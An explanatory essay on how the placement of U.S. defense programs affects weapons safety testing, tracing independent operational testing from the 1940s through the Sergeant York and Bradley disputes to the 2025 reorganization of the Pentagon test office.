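# How the Organizational Placement of Defense Technology Programs Has Shaped Their Safety Testing

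## Who builds, buys, uses and tests military technology

Armed forces get new equipment through programs, which are teams with a budget, a schedule and an official in charge. Most U.S. programs are in the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. A program there may belong to a research agency, an office that buys weapons, or a command that fights with them. Its organizational placement is the organization it belongs to and the official it answers to. Placement strongly affects who tests the equipment, how early and how hard they test it, and who hears about the failures.

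Officers, engineers and members of Congress have long disagreed about how best to organize testing. Some want testers outside the program, so that their careers don't depend on a good result, while others want them inside it, close to the engineers who can fix what breaks. A third group cares less about who runs the tests than about technical authority, meaning an engineering office whose approval a program needs and whose decisions it cannot overrule.

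Much of what testers learn about a weapon's safety comes from tests with other names. Reliability tests can show that a gun overheats, and live-fire tests can show that a fuel tank would burn the crew. So the history of safety testing is largely the history of weapons testing in general.

### One weapon, three possible homes

Suppose an engineer proposes an armored gun truck with a crew of three, a small radar, and a gun that aims itself at drones. The radar could, for example, mistake a friendly helicopter for a target, or the ammunition under the crew's seats could explode when the truck hits a mine.

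The truck might begin in a research agency, whose main job is to invent and demonstrate technology. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Managers there build their reputations by showing that something doubtful can work at all, so they need a convincing demonstration, such as the truck bringing down a drone while visitors watch. A failure does them fairly little harm, since everyone expects some research to fail. Critics fault them for timid projects and for inventions that nobody adopts. Managers therefore have little reason to ask how the truck will behave after three months of mud, maintained by a mechanic with six weeks' training.

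If the demonstration goes well, the truck may move to a program office, the acquisition team responsible for a weapon's cost, schedule and performance. Superiors reward the program manager for delivering what the contract describes, on time and within budget, and Congress complains when costs grow. A test that finds a dangerous turret therefore means delay and expense for the manager. Early in the program, the repair is cheap, and the office has the engineers and money to make it. Late in the program, when a production line is waiting, the same finding is much less welcome, and a successor may well take the blame if a bad truck enters service.

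An operational command, which fights with the equipment, might also buy the truck directly, as U.S. Special Operations Command can. Its officers are responsible for missions and lives, and they have most reason to fear that a drone will kill a soldier while a working gun sits in a warehouse. They know the conditions of use better than anyone, and they will often accept a flaw they understand. But they want the truck soon, and they tend to have fewer engineers who can tell whether a flaw is minor or could kill someone.

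### How the truck would go through testing

Developmental testing comes first. *An Introduction to Operational Testing and AFOTEC* (Benson 1991), a short history and handbook of the Air Force's test center, describes it as engineering work that checks a system against its contract specifications in a controlled setting, often beginning in a laboratory. For the gun truck, this would mean measuring how far away the radar can detect targets and how quickly the turret stops. Specialists, including test pilots and contractors' technicians, do much of the work.

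In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the truck. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines operational testing as field testing "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. The truck is effective if it shoots down drones. Suitability is whether a unit can keep the truck in use, and it covers reliability, maintenance and safety.

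The Army's trial of its Multiple Launch Rocket System in 1982 and 1983 gives an idea of the scale of operational testing. DOT&E's *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983*, the first annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office, records that crews trained for 14 weeks and then spent six weeks in field exercises at Fort Bliss, Texas. Two-thirds of the exercises included electronic warfare, and a tenth included nuclear, biological or chemical conditions. Crews also fired 144 rockets to measure accuracy. A controlled test could have measured accuracy too, but only the field exercises could show whether soldiers could operate the launcher under jamming.

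The live-fire section of *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the military, requires testers to load a vehicle with all the fuel and explosives it would carry in combat and fire at it with munitions an enemy would probably use. Their main concern must be casualties among the people inside. The tests must take place early enough for engineers to correct the design before production increases. For missiles and mass-produced munitions, testers instead fire the weapon at realistic targets. The Secretary of Defense may waive the full test as unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify that to Congress and explain how else the Pentagon will evaluate the system.

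Each military service has its own agency for operational testing, separate from the program offices. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these agencies. Its staff approve the test plans, watch the tests, analyze the data and report their findings, but they do not run the tests.

Before the full-rate production decision, which is the decision to buy in quantity, a factory builds a small batch in what officials call low-rate initial production. Under the U.S. Code, the batch should be the smallest that can supply trucks for operational tests, set up the production line and let output rise in an orderly way. A design fault that testers find before the decision requires a redesign and changes to a few trucks, while one found afterwards may mean recalling hundreds.

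### How the testers became separate

In May 1941 the Army Air Forces set up the Air Proving Ground to test new aircraft in their combat roles, and its head reported directly to the chief of staff. By the 1950s, Benson writes, it had 12,000 people and examples of almost every aircraft and missile in service. The Air Force abolished it as a separate command in 1957, amid large budget cuts. The official reason was that missiles and the need for faster production had made such testing obsolete, but Benson suspects that the testing schedule was a deeper reason. Operational testing was the seventh of eight phases, so the Proving Ground usually received a weapon after production had begun, and its findings seemed to contribute little despite its independence from the developer.

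For about the next 15 years, the commands that flew the aircraft did the Air Force's operational testing, and their findings also came too late to change designs. The Navy, by contrast, had kept its own test force since the Second World War.

The Vietnam War reopened the matter. Defense Department studies found combat deficiencies in 21 of 22 weapon systems sent to Southeast Asia between 1965 and 1970. Only three of the 22 had undergone operational testing before the decision to produce them, and critics linked the deficiencies to the lack of testing. The figures are weaker evidence for that link than they seem, because at least two of the three tested systems also had deficiencies. They do show that such testing was rare.

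On July 1, 1970, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a commission that reported to the president, recommended that every service have an operational test organization independent of both the developer and the user, reporting directly to the service's chief. Many in the Pentagon and Congress had come to believe that the operating commands, which used the weapons, also had too much of a stake in big programs to do all the testing. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard repeated the recommendation in February 1971, and that November Congress required the Pentagon to submit operational test data before it bought weapons. The Navy's test force became the first independent agency in 1971, and the Army created one in 1972. The Air Force waited until auditors criticized the delay, then opened its center on January 1, 1974. The Marine Corps followed in 1978.

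These agencies still belonged to the services that wanted the weapons, and in the Pentagon a single official oversaw both developmental and operational testing. Congress split that job in September 1983 by creating the Pentagon test office. It passed the live-fire law in 1986, when lawmakers still had in mind the disputes over the Sergeant York air-defense gun and the Bradley troop carrier. In December 1987 Congress limited the office's director to an advisory role in developmental testing.

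### What the law requires, and of whom

The strictest rules apply to a "major defense acquisition program", and whether the gun truck is one depends mostly on its expected cost. Under the U.S. Code's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a program qualifies if the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion on research, development and testing, or more than $4.5 billion on procurement, in 2024 dollars. Congress set those thresholds in December 2025, and they are higher, even after inflation, than the old ones of $300 million and $1.8 billion in 1990 dollars. The Secretary of Defense can also designate a program as major.

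For a major gun truck program, the U.S. Code lays down a fixed order:

- The Director approves the operational test plan in writing, including the money for it, and decides how many trucks the testers get.
- Troops carry out the test. The contractor's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat. Computer modeling or a review of documents cannot replace the field test.
- The Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the truck is effective and suitable.
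- The report goes to the Secretary, to two under secretaries and to the defense committees of Congress, and the committees must receive exactly the same text as the Secretary.
- Only then may the Pentagon make the final decision to go to full-rate production.

The law requires a report but not a favorable one, so officials can buy a thousand trucks after reading that the truck is unsuitable. They can also send trucks to the field before the report exists, and the Director must then report as soon as practicable. On safety, the Director's duty is to see that concerns from the operational test reach the program manager in time to affect the program's decisions. That duty does not extend to what the manager does with them.

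Smaller or faster programs avoid much of this. The middle tier of acquisition, a quicker purchasing route that Congress created in November 2015, is for projects expected to finish within two to five years, and the law excludes them from the definition of a major program whatever they cost. The U.S. Code calls for a process to demonstrate and evaluate a prototype in an operational environment, but it does not reserve that work for an independent tester. A middle tier manager may have in-house testing and certification experts so that the program can run, as far as practicable, without technical help from elsewhere in the department. The manager may also request waivers of rules that add cost or delay "with little or no value". The Pentagon test office can put such a program on its oversight list, but in February 2026 the list held 15 of roughly 110 active middle tier efforts, according to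 findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Test office staff warned the auditors that the services could use the route to sidestep the testing laws.

For urgent purchases, when the Secretary determines in writing that a shortcoming has caused combat deaths or injuries, or probably will, a senior official may waive laws on testing whatever would fix it. The goal is a contract within 15 days. The U.S. Code still requires an operational assessment, under procedures that the Director prescribes, and whoever decides on deployment must be told of any deficiency. But the process may not make a deficiency the determining factor in that decision.

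There is a good argument for buying weapons before they are fully tested. If drones are killing soldiers this month, a gun that hits half the drones now is better than a tested gun in two years, and holding back every flawed weapon would lead to deaths that test reports don't include. The argument is weaker for harms the buyers have not anticipated. A few days of testing can show that the gun misses, but a rare fault that makes it aim at a friendly helicopter may take months of use to appear.

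In December 2025 Congress created another testing route, mainly for software. A note to the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* no longer requires an initial operational test of programs that the Secretary designates, or of new software programs and their associated hardware. Instead, the services' testers gather data continuously. The Director gets unrestricted access to the raw data and judges whether they are sufficient, but may not require a particular test plan or approve one in advance.

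### Five parts of independence

Testers called "independent" may be free of a program in one respect and tied to it in another. It helps to consider separately who appoints the tester, who pays, who controls access to the system and its data, who may publish the results, and who may stop the system from being fielded.

The commander of a service test agency reports to the service's chief, not to the program manager, but is usually an officer of the service that wants the weapon. The Director of the Pentagon test office is a civilian whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, solely on fitness and without regard to party. The president may remove the Director but must tell Congress why. In 1993 Congress deleted a clause under which the Director reported directly to the Secretary of Defense. A year later it gave the Director the right, still in the U.S. Code, to take views directly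 to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary without anyone's approval.

By law, a program pays for its own operational and live-fire tests, so a manager who is short of money has a reason to want a smaller test. According to DOT&E, when the Army tested candidates for a new field radio on an accelerated schedule in November 1982, its testers got four of about 20 planned sets and four weeks instead of 11, and could not meet all their objectives. On major programs, the power of DOT&E's Director over test funding and the number of test articles now guards against such cuts. The Air Force tried another remedy in fiscal 1991 by pooling its operational test money in one account.

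On paper, the Director may see any department record the Director considers necessary and may send observers to any operational test. Congress has given the Director the same rights at the Missile Defense Agency, a research agency that also fields weapons. In practice, Benson explains, the Air Force's testers borrowed most of their people and equipment from the operating commands and often shared test aircraft with the developmental team, though they interpreted the data on their own. The developer also had to certify a system as ready before the final, purely operational phase of testing could begin. For urgent purchases, the Secretary decides when and how the Director sees the data.

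Testers have little influence over a program if they cannot report its faults outside the service. The Director must send Congress an annual report by January 31, including a version without secrecy restrictions, and the services may attach comments but cannot withhold it. This duty is to Congress, and public access depends much more on the department's practice, which can change quickly. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that in August 2026 two members of Congress demanded an explanation after the office had removed all its public reports from its website.

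No tester in this system has a veto over fielding. The closest power is the Director's written approval of test plans, because a major program cannot lawfully reach full-rate production without an operational test, and the test cannot take place without an approved plan. The Director can use this power only to delay a program, and doing so takes staff, of whom the office has had far fewer since the 2025 cuts. Once the test report is in, the officials who buy the weapon decide whether to go ahead. For Special Operations Command's own rapid purchases, Congress has at least specified who must accept the risk. The U.S. Code allows an item with a deficiency to be deployed only if the commander determines that the deficiency is acceptable for reasons of national security.

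## The case for testers who do not answer to the program

The sponsors of the Pentagon test office wanted to stop weapons buyers from judging their own purchases. *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, from the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, traces the office to the Military Reform Caucus, which Gary Hart, a liberal Democratic senator, and William Whitehurst, a conservative Republican representative, founded in 1981. The caucus soon had more than 150 members. In 1983 GAO told Congress that many weapons reached the troops before anyone had shown what they could do in realistic combat conditions, and that the Pentagon's testers might have conflicts of interest with the contractors. The Pentagon's deputy inspector general testified that the tests relied too heavily on those contractors.

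Senators David Pryor, a Democrat, and William Roth, Nancy Kassebaum and Charles Grassley, all Republicans, introduced the bill. John Tower, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, strongly opposed it, but the Senate adopted it 91 to 5. POGO has a stake in this history because its predecessor gave journalists material on failed tests during the campaign.

### The argument

A bad test result means delay and expense for a program manager. If the tester works for that manager, the manager decides how many prototypes the tester gets, how long the test lasts and when it takes place. A manager under pressure will tend to provide fewer prototypes and schedule shorter, later tests. This can happen without anyone lying, because the manager may sincerely believe that the engineers will fix the weapon, and each cut will have a respectable reason, such as a shortage of prototypes.

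The same pressure continues after the test, when someone must decide which trials to count, what to compare the weapon with and how to word the summary. According to Winslow Wheeler of POGO, the bill was meant to stop manufacturers from designing or scoring the tests and to stop a weapon's advocates from writing the reports on it.

The proposed remedy is to assign testing to people whose careers do not depend on the weapon, and to let them report without going through people whose careers do. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a study of 13 weapons, the test office's effectiveness depends on its independence and its right to report directly to Congress. GAO also found that program and service officials typically wanted less testing than the office did and were willing to accept more risk in production decisions.

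Former directors of the office make a similar case. J. Michael Gilmore, its director when POGO wrote, argued that the Pentagon should know whether a weapon is useful to troops before it commits to production. One of his examples was the P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. The Navy's first test plan covered engineering requirements, such as flying a certain distance with a certain load, but neither of the aircraft's two main combat missions. Gilmore's office rejected the plan, and the Navy's own operational testers agreed that combat tests were essential. In those tests the P-8A proved ineffective at searching wide areas for submarines. The Navy's first plan was honest, but its omission of the combat missions is the kind of leniency the argument predicts.

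### The Sergeant York gun

The Army began the Sergeant York program in February 1977 to protect its forward troops from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. The weapon, also called DIVAD for "division air defense", was a pair of 40 mm guns on an old tank chassis, with a radar to find targets and a computer to aim. The Army planned to buy 614 of these weapons for about $4 billion and to have the first unit ready in six and a half years. To go that fast, it cut back supervision and testing. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army's managers held a two-day review each quarter at each of the two competing contractors and otherwise relied on the contractors' reports. The managers postponed the tests of cold-weather operation and of durability under battlefield stress until after production had begun.

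Ford Aerospace won the competition in May 1981. Its contract gave the Army three yearly options to buy guns at fixed prices, and each option had to be used by a set date, whether or not the gun worked. The prices were good, and Army officials argued that waiting would lose them. In May 1982 they used the first option, although the latest test had not shown that Ford had corrected all the prototype's faults. The Army's test agencies then tried three times to show that the prototype was ready for production, but stopped after judging it unfit for testing.

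GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability*, published in January 1983, reported that the prime contractor and the Army's project manager were directing reliability tests together, instead of the Army normally using agencies independent of the project manager. The reformers in Congress objected to almost exactly this arrangement.

The Army's operational testers got an improved prototype in the summer of 1983, but only for 11 days. They could not fire at aerial targets because no available drone resembled the threat. DOT&E records that they had eight devices to track the positions of up to 15 participants.

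The test office became law on September 24, 1983, and opened that November, when the Army still had only prototypes of the Sergeant York gun. The gun's famous test failures came in 1985. Accounts of the office often present it as a reaction to the gun, and POGO's *Fact Sheet* attributes its creation partly to the Sergeant York's "embarrassing test failures". The dates do not support this if the phrase means the 1985 failures. Lawmakers could have known of earlier trouble, since GAO had already reported on it, and it may have helped the bill. The tests that ended the program were the new office's first prominent case. The law's new rule on production did not bind the Sergeant York because, as the Pentagon pointed out, the decision to produce the gun came before the law.

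The first production gun arrived in March 1984, five months late. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering then told the Army not to use its third option until it had solid test results. The first real check on the program therefore came from a senior official on the developers' side of the Pentagon, not from the new office. The Army ran a limited test that July, but it had too little realism and too few trials to be conclusive.

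Critics thought the Army's tests were misleading as well as limited. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) called one test phony because the targets carried radar amplifiers. Representative Denny Smith of Oregon accused the Army of faking results, including those from tests using drones with radar reflectors, according to Defense Media Network. A small drone may need a reflector to look like a full-sized aircraft on radar, so using one does not prove fraud. But too strong a reflector makes the test easier than battle.

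In September 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed further production of the gun until the Army had done more tests. The new tests cost $54 million, Time reported, and Congress would release more money for the gun only if Weinberger certified that it met its contract specifications.

The developmental half of the series ran from December 1984 to May 1985. The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications that the Army tested. Its power system was supposed to run for 260 hours between failures but ran for only 36. Another shortfall was a safety hazard, because the driver sometimes had his head outside the hatch and no sound warned him that the turret was turning.

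The operational test, from April to June 1985, was the first attempt to try the gun in a realistic battle. In half-hour trials, aircraft attacked a force that had either the Sergeant York or the Vulcan, the older gun it was to replace. The Army's criterion was a 27 to 36 percent reduction in the force's losses to air attack compared with the Vulcan. Some Army evaluators worried that the 51 valid trials were too few. GAO described four interpretations of the results.

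| Who evaluated | What they relied on | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| The Army center that ran the experiment | Mostly the 1,200 or more chances the gun had to engage an aircraft | Ineffective in its mission |
| The Army's operational test agency | The trials, leaving out those in which it judged the aircraft harmless | Met the Army's criterion, but broke down too often and took too long to repair |
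| The office of the Secretary of the Army | The trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
| The Pentagon test office | The same data | Better than the Vulcan, but did not adequately protect the force and was unsuitable for combat |

The Army's assessments of the gun became more favorable as they moved up the chain of command. The Pentagon disputed that interpretation, telling GAO that the center's report was only an early look and that later evaluators had more and better data. It added that the Army had conceded one serious weakness, against helicopters hovering beyond the gun's design range. The repair figures were harder to dispute. The Army wanted the gun ready for use 90 percent of the time, but in the test it was ready at most 64 percent of the time. The Army's test agency estimated that waiting for parts and paperwork would reduce this to 33 percent.

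Weinberger accepted the Pentagon test office's assessment and cancelled the Sgt. York gun program on August 27, 1985, after the Army had spent $1.8 billion and received 64 guns by GAO's count. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985), he admitted rejecting the advice of "a lot of very trusted and able people". Five days before the cancellation, senior Army officials had told him that an abrupt stop would be unwise and uneconomic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986).

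The gun's defenders thought the test was unfair. Pilots playing the Soviet side could hover up to six kilometers from their targets. The Army had argued that real pilots could not hit anything from that distance over the cloudy, rolling country of Europe, but Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that Pentagon officials overruled the Army. The defenders had a point, because the result depended heavily on an assumption about the enemy that outsiders had chosen. A shorter range would have made the gun look better, but it would not have made it any easier to keep running.

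Only some aspects of the test office's independence were decisive here. The Army ran the trials and collected the data, and its own experimenters had also found the gun ineffective. The test office contributed a second assessment, which reached Secretary Weinberger without passing through the Army's leaders. Jack Krings, the office's director, had no power to stop the gun, unlike the Navy engineers who can refuse to certify a submarine as safe. Weinberger had that power, and Congress had given him a strong reason to use it by attaching a condition to the funding.

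The Sergeant York is weaker evidence that light testing produces bad weapons. The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System under a similar fast plan and had it in service in just over six years. GAO attributed this partly to a simpler weapon, with no radar and no moving targets, and partly to time set aside for an operational test before full-scale production. GAO also did not blame the Sergeant York's technical faults on the fast schedule. Earlier realistic tests might not have saved the gun, but they could have exposed its faults before the Army ordered 146 guns.

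### The Bradley and the live-fire law

The Bradley is a tracked vehicle, armed with a 25 mm gun and antitank missiles, that carries infantry into battle alongside tanks. The dispute over it in the mid-1980s concerned the safety of the soldiers inside when an enemy weapon hit the vehicle.

Army engineers had mostly answered such questions with computer models. The models for armored vehicles were based on Canadian firing trials that ended in 1959, and American testers had seldom fired at complete vehicles since then. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) found that the models handled the main causes of casualties poorly, if at all. The Army also did much of its test firing at targets without fuel or ammunition, the things most likely to burn or explode.

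James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the Secretary of Defense's staff, wanted to fire Soviet weapons at American vehicles loaded as they would be for combat. He ran the Joint Live Fire program, which began in 1984 to conduct such tests. Only the Air Force supported the program when the Pentagon first proposed it. The other services supported it after the Pentagon agreed that they would not have to pay for the targets. As a result, nobody was responsible for supplying vehicles, and Burton's testers spent much of their time looking for them.

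The Army soon took the Bradley out of the joint program, saying it could test the vehicle earlier and on a larger scale and provide the vehicles itself. The Secretary's staff kept the right to oversee the work. In the first phase in 1985, the Army fired 68 shots at vehicles and components, ten of them at fully loaded Bradleys.

GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) concluded that the Army's test results did not give a realistic picture. It found that the Army had chosen test conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable, and that the Army's report left out the casualties and total losses to expect in combat. The Pentagon official who monitored the tests reported that the Army had avoided destroying vehicles by aiming away from critical areas. He also warned that the ammunition on board would be a major hazard to the crew, and that burning aluminum vapor from the armor and halon gas from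 the fire extinguishers could be dangerous too. His main measure was casualties per shot rather than damage to the vehicle.

General Maxwell Thurman, the Army's vice chief of staff, replied at a House hearing on January 28, 1986, where Burton also testified. According to *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023), a repost of the Army's testimony, Thurman said that the Secretary's staff had approved the test plan and that both they and GAO had watched the firing. He said the Army saw no need to fire shots it already knew would destroy the vehicle. It had refused to fire at random points, he said, because engineers who want to learn about a specific effect must hit a specific spot.

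Thurman also disputed the casualty counts. On one shot the Pentagon's analyst counted five casualties and the Army three, partly because the analyst treated a ruptured eardrum as a casualty. A general sitting beside Thurman had ruptured an eardrum in Vietnam and then won the Distinguished Service Cross in the same action. Thurman added that the Army's Surgeon General did not accept that the halon was toxic to the crew.

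Above all, Thurman argued that a crew's survival depends on speed, tactics and the ability to shoot first, as well as on the thickness of its armor. The Bradley had far more firepower than the M113 carrier it replaced. Another Army general compared the Bradley to the F-15, a fighter that almost any hit would cripple but that survives by speed and agility.

Thurman was right that live-fire tests measure only part of a vehicle's ability to survive. As GAO explained, these tests measure what happens after a hit, so they leave out everything that helps a vehicle avoid being hit. But they were meant to measure only the effects of a hit, and good tactics do not make stored ammunition safer once a warhead penetrates the vehicle's side.

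His case against random shots was also reasonable. GAO recognized a tradeoff between learning as much as possible from a few expensive shots and getting an unbiased sample. The Army could reasonably choose to learn more from each shot, but then it could not use the results to say how many soldiers a typical hit would kill. The weakest claim was that the Army already knew the outcome. GAO noted that firing at fully loaded targets had produced several surprises that other methods might have missed.

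GAO sided only partly with Burton on the Army's models. It recommended that the Pentagon's next report combine the firing results with the models, and the Pentagon did so.

The second phase began in March 1986. Burton questioned both the results the Army had reported to Congress and the way it was running the new tests. In April the Army's chief of staff suspended the firing, which resumed in October after two outside panels advised on how to conduct it. Meanwhile a different official took over the joint program from Burton. GAO wrote that the change seemed to end the mistrust, but the other armored-vehicle tests stayed far behind schedule. The aircraft half had gone much more smoothly under Burton because its testers were willing to fire at components loaded with fuel and ammunition, and he trusted them. The Army's vehicle testers had wanted to rely on their models. Outside oversight seems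 to have been slow and quarrelsome mainly where the overseer and the testers disagreed about the purpose of the test.

Bradley production continued during the tests. GAO expected the Army to have bought more than 5,000 of its planned 6,882 vehicles by the time the tests ended in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). By then, fixing any fault the testers found would mean refitting thousands of vehicles.

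Congress used the defense authorization act for fiscal 1987 to create the general live-fire requirement and to order more tests of the Bradley. The Army had to compare its own "high survivability" version with a "minimum casualty" vehicle that the Secretary's staff had encouraged. Congress sided with Burton on two main points, the use of fully loaded vehicles and the priority given to casualties. It also required the services to provide targets for tests of new weapons, but not for tests of weapons already in service. The act did not settle how testers should choose their aim points.

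GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) lists the Army's changes to the Bradley, including extra armor against 30 mm shells and antitank warheads, turret liners to protect the crew from flying fragments, and new arrangements for storing fuel and ammunition. The Army also altered the fire extinguishers and fitted a more powerful engine. Several of these changes address hazards that the Pentagon's monitor had reported in 1985. However, Thurman had already asked for improvement money at the hearing, so the Army might have made some of them anyway. After the 1991 Gulf War, crews told GAO that they felt safer in the newer A2 model than in older ones, but their reports don't show how many lives the changes saved.

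Burton was only partly independent. He did not work for the Army, he could watch the firing and see the data, and he could make his disagreement known to Congress. But the Army owned the vehicles and picked the aim points, and Burton's superiors were in the research and engineering office, which also oversaw weapons development. He did not have the legal protections of the Pentagon test office's director, and the Pentagon could replace a colonel without giving anyone a reason.

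## The case for testing inside the program

The Army kept buying Bradleys while its testers and James Burton argued about how to shoot at them in tests. One possible lesson is that Burton needed more power. Another is that the argument came years too late, and that someone who knew how ammunition burns should have helped the engineers when they first decided where to store it in the vehicle. People who draw the second lesson want testers in the program from the beginning, working beside the engineers and the troops who will use the weapon.

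### How late testing goes wrong

Suppose the turret of the gun truck throws hot cartridge cases toward the driver's hatch. A soldier riding in the first prototype would notice within an hour, and an engineer could fit a deflector that week. If no soldier rides in the truck until a factory has built 40, the same fix requires new drawings, a contract change and work on every truck. The manager then has a reason to play down the hazard, so finding a fault late also makes people less willing to admit it.

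The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), by a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, describes testing on major programs as a sequence. The contractor tests first, then the government's developmental testers, then the operational testers, and each hand-off of results wastes time and knowledge. Officials have long had a slogan, "test once, use the data many times", but the board found that they often fail to follow it. Sometimes the government's testers are not ready to join a contractor's test, and sometimes a test range's schedule changes.

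What a weapon has to do also changes over time. Officials set a program's requirements early, based on the enemy they expect, and operational testers may try the weapon years later against the enemy as it is by then. The gun truck could meet every line of its contract and still fail against a kind of drone that didn't exist when the Army signed. Software developers have the opposite complaint, that testers grade them against old requirements the users have since abandoned. Both problems come from the years between the requirement and the test. The board's remedy was to put threat specialists in program offices, so that a manager would learn of a new drone early enough to accept the risk openly or plan an upgrade.

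### What software developers do instead

Many software companies no longer treat testing as a separate stage. They release a small change, watch what happens, and fix or extend it. The board's main military example was Kessel Run, an Air Force program that writes software for air operations centers, the command posts that direct air campaigns. Developmental and operational testers work with its programmers, alongside automated tests. In a December 2021 briefing, the program reported a delivery every 3.3 hours on average across all its applications, and about eight hours between committing to write code and running it in live use. It routinely released software before the testers had formally finished. Programmers added the bugs that users found to the same list as those the testers had found.

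This is an impressive record, though the figures are the program's own. The case is also a favorable one, because the software was not safety-critical and a programmer can usually replace a bad change quickly, which is not possible with a turret. The board recommended that new programs separate out safety-critical software, put it through more intensive testing and certification, and use the fast method for the rest. It also found that no weapon program was then using the Pentagon's special purchasing route for software, so there was little direct evidence of how the method works on weapons.

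Recent American work on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, shows how easily a program can move quickly but fail to learn from its tests. The board reported that developers, under pressure to deploy quickly, skipped gradual component tests and went straight to flights of the complete missile, most of which failed. It advised them to "test to learn", beginning with the parts. Continuous testing done properly means more tests, and much of the saving comes from running the cheap ones first.

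Reformers also hope to do more testing by computer simulation, which is necessary for some conditions because no ground facility can fully reproduce hypersonic flight. But the board concluded that simulation would not replace live tests, and it is not always cheaper. The Navy used a physical test to learn how the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* would withstand shock, and a simulation would have cost about three times as much.

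### The cost of waiting

The most serious moral argument for bringing testing closer to the program is that when a good weapon arrives late, the soldiers who needed it suffer, while an outside tester usually faces no penalty.

Suppose drones kill four soldiers a month in the units that would get the gun truck, and the truck would prevent half of those deaths. Delaying the truck six months for more testing would then lead to 12 more deaths. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the tests would reveal a fault that would otherwise kill 50 soldiers, testing would save five lives on average, and the Army should send the truck now. If the chance is three in ten, testing would save 15 on average, and the Army should wait.

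Nobody knows that chance before the test. A manager who believes in the truck will probably estimate that it is low, and a tester who has watched many weapons fail may think it is high. So the calculation shows that delay has a downside, but not who should decide whether to accept it. It also assumes that the Army must choose between testing and fielding, when it could send 20 trucks to the front and keep testing five.

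Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave speed and cost as his reasons for shrinking the Pentagon test office on May 27, 2025. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He said these functions made it harder for the department to get the best systems to the troops quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its legally required duties and a staff of 30 civilians and up to 15 military personnel.

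The memo is only a page and a half long, and Hegseth did not name a weapon that the office had delayed or a test that it had duplicated. He was right that the office had taken on work beyond its original legal duties, including programs on aircraft survivability and on tactics that several services share, but that does not show the work was useless. He argued for a smaller outside office and did not propose putting testers inside weapons programs. Someone could accept his whole argument without moving a program's own testing any earlier.

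### Jones's proposal

Two months later, in *After DOT&E*, Marcus Jones (2025) tried to explain how testing should work after the cuts, which the memo had not done. Jones writes from the Energetics Technology Center, which works on explosives and propellants. People in that field have a stake in how testing is done because they want new materials to reach weapons sooner.

Jones reports that some program offices call the Pentagon test office's process a "black box". Engineers describe long waits, unclear feedback and late demands for tests that nobody had mentioned at the start. He concedes that some of those demands produced critical insights, but argues that others led to a lot of rework without anyone explaining what evidence would have been enough.

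His most concrete complaints concern munitions testing. An experienced chemical engineer described testers judging CL-20, a powerful newer explosive, by criteria developed for an older one, HMX, which can produce misleading results that make the new material look worse than it is. In other cases, testers repeat environmental or mechanical trials on identical rounds whose components have already passed. But both complaints are about outdated methods, which a tester inside the program could also use.

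Jones would put small teams of experienced testers and digital engineers inside the program executive offices, each of which manages a group of related programs. The teams would help managers plan tests from the start, check the assumptions in computer models and decide early which questions need a physical trial. But he would hold the physical trials at a few specialized sites, such as White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, that have no organizational tie to the developers. He considers this separation essential to avoiding conflicts of interest.

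He also wants to keep the Pentagon test office legally independent. It would stop approving plans in advance and would judge whether a program's data were good enough, much as it now does on the alternative route that Congress created in December 2025. Several of his other recommendations would bind programs more tightly than the present rules do:

- Congress would get unclassified operational test results that neither the services nor the acquisition offices could alter.
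- Congress would also get regular reports on waivers that let fast-track programs skip operational testing.
- Operational testers would have their own stable funding, out of reach of the services' weapons programs.
- Any new munition or vehicle with novel materials, warheads or propulsion would undergo live-fire testing, whatever route the program used.

Jones doubts parts of his own case. The services' testers, who would take over much of the work, are already short of staff and equipment, and without common standards each service might invent its own methods. A former head of Army testing warned that early tests of an immature system can produce inaccurate data. Jones also cites a 2015 GAO finding that serious disputes between the test office and programs were rare. He writes that programs often fail "because systems do not work as intended" and that testers must be free to reveal it.

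His essay consists of arguments and reported complaints. He does not count how often late demands caused delay or give an example of an embedded team finding a fault that outsiders missed. Even so, it is telling that he saw the May 2025 cuts as an opportunity and would still place so many outside checks on his embedded teams.

### The 2025 study of test policy

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) provided more systematic evidence. It examined whether the Pentagon's testing rules encouraged the methods that leading companies use to develop complicated products quickly. GAO had already found that the Pentagon's 79 major programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from about ten years for a similar group in 2019.

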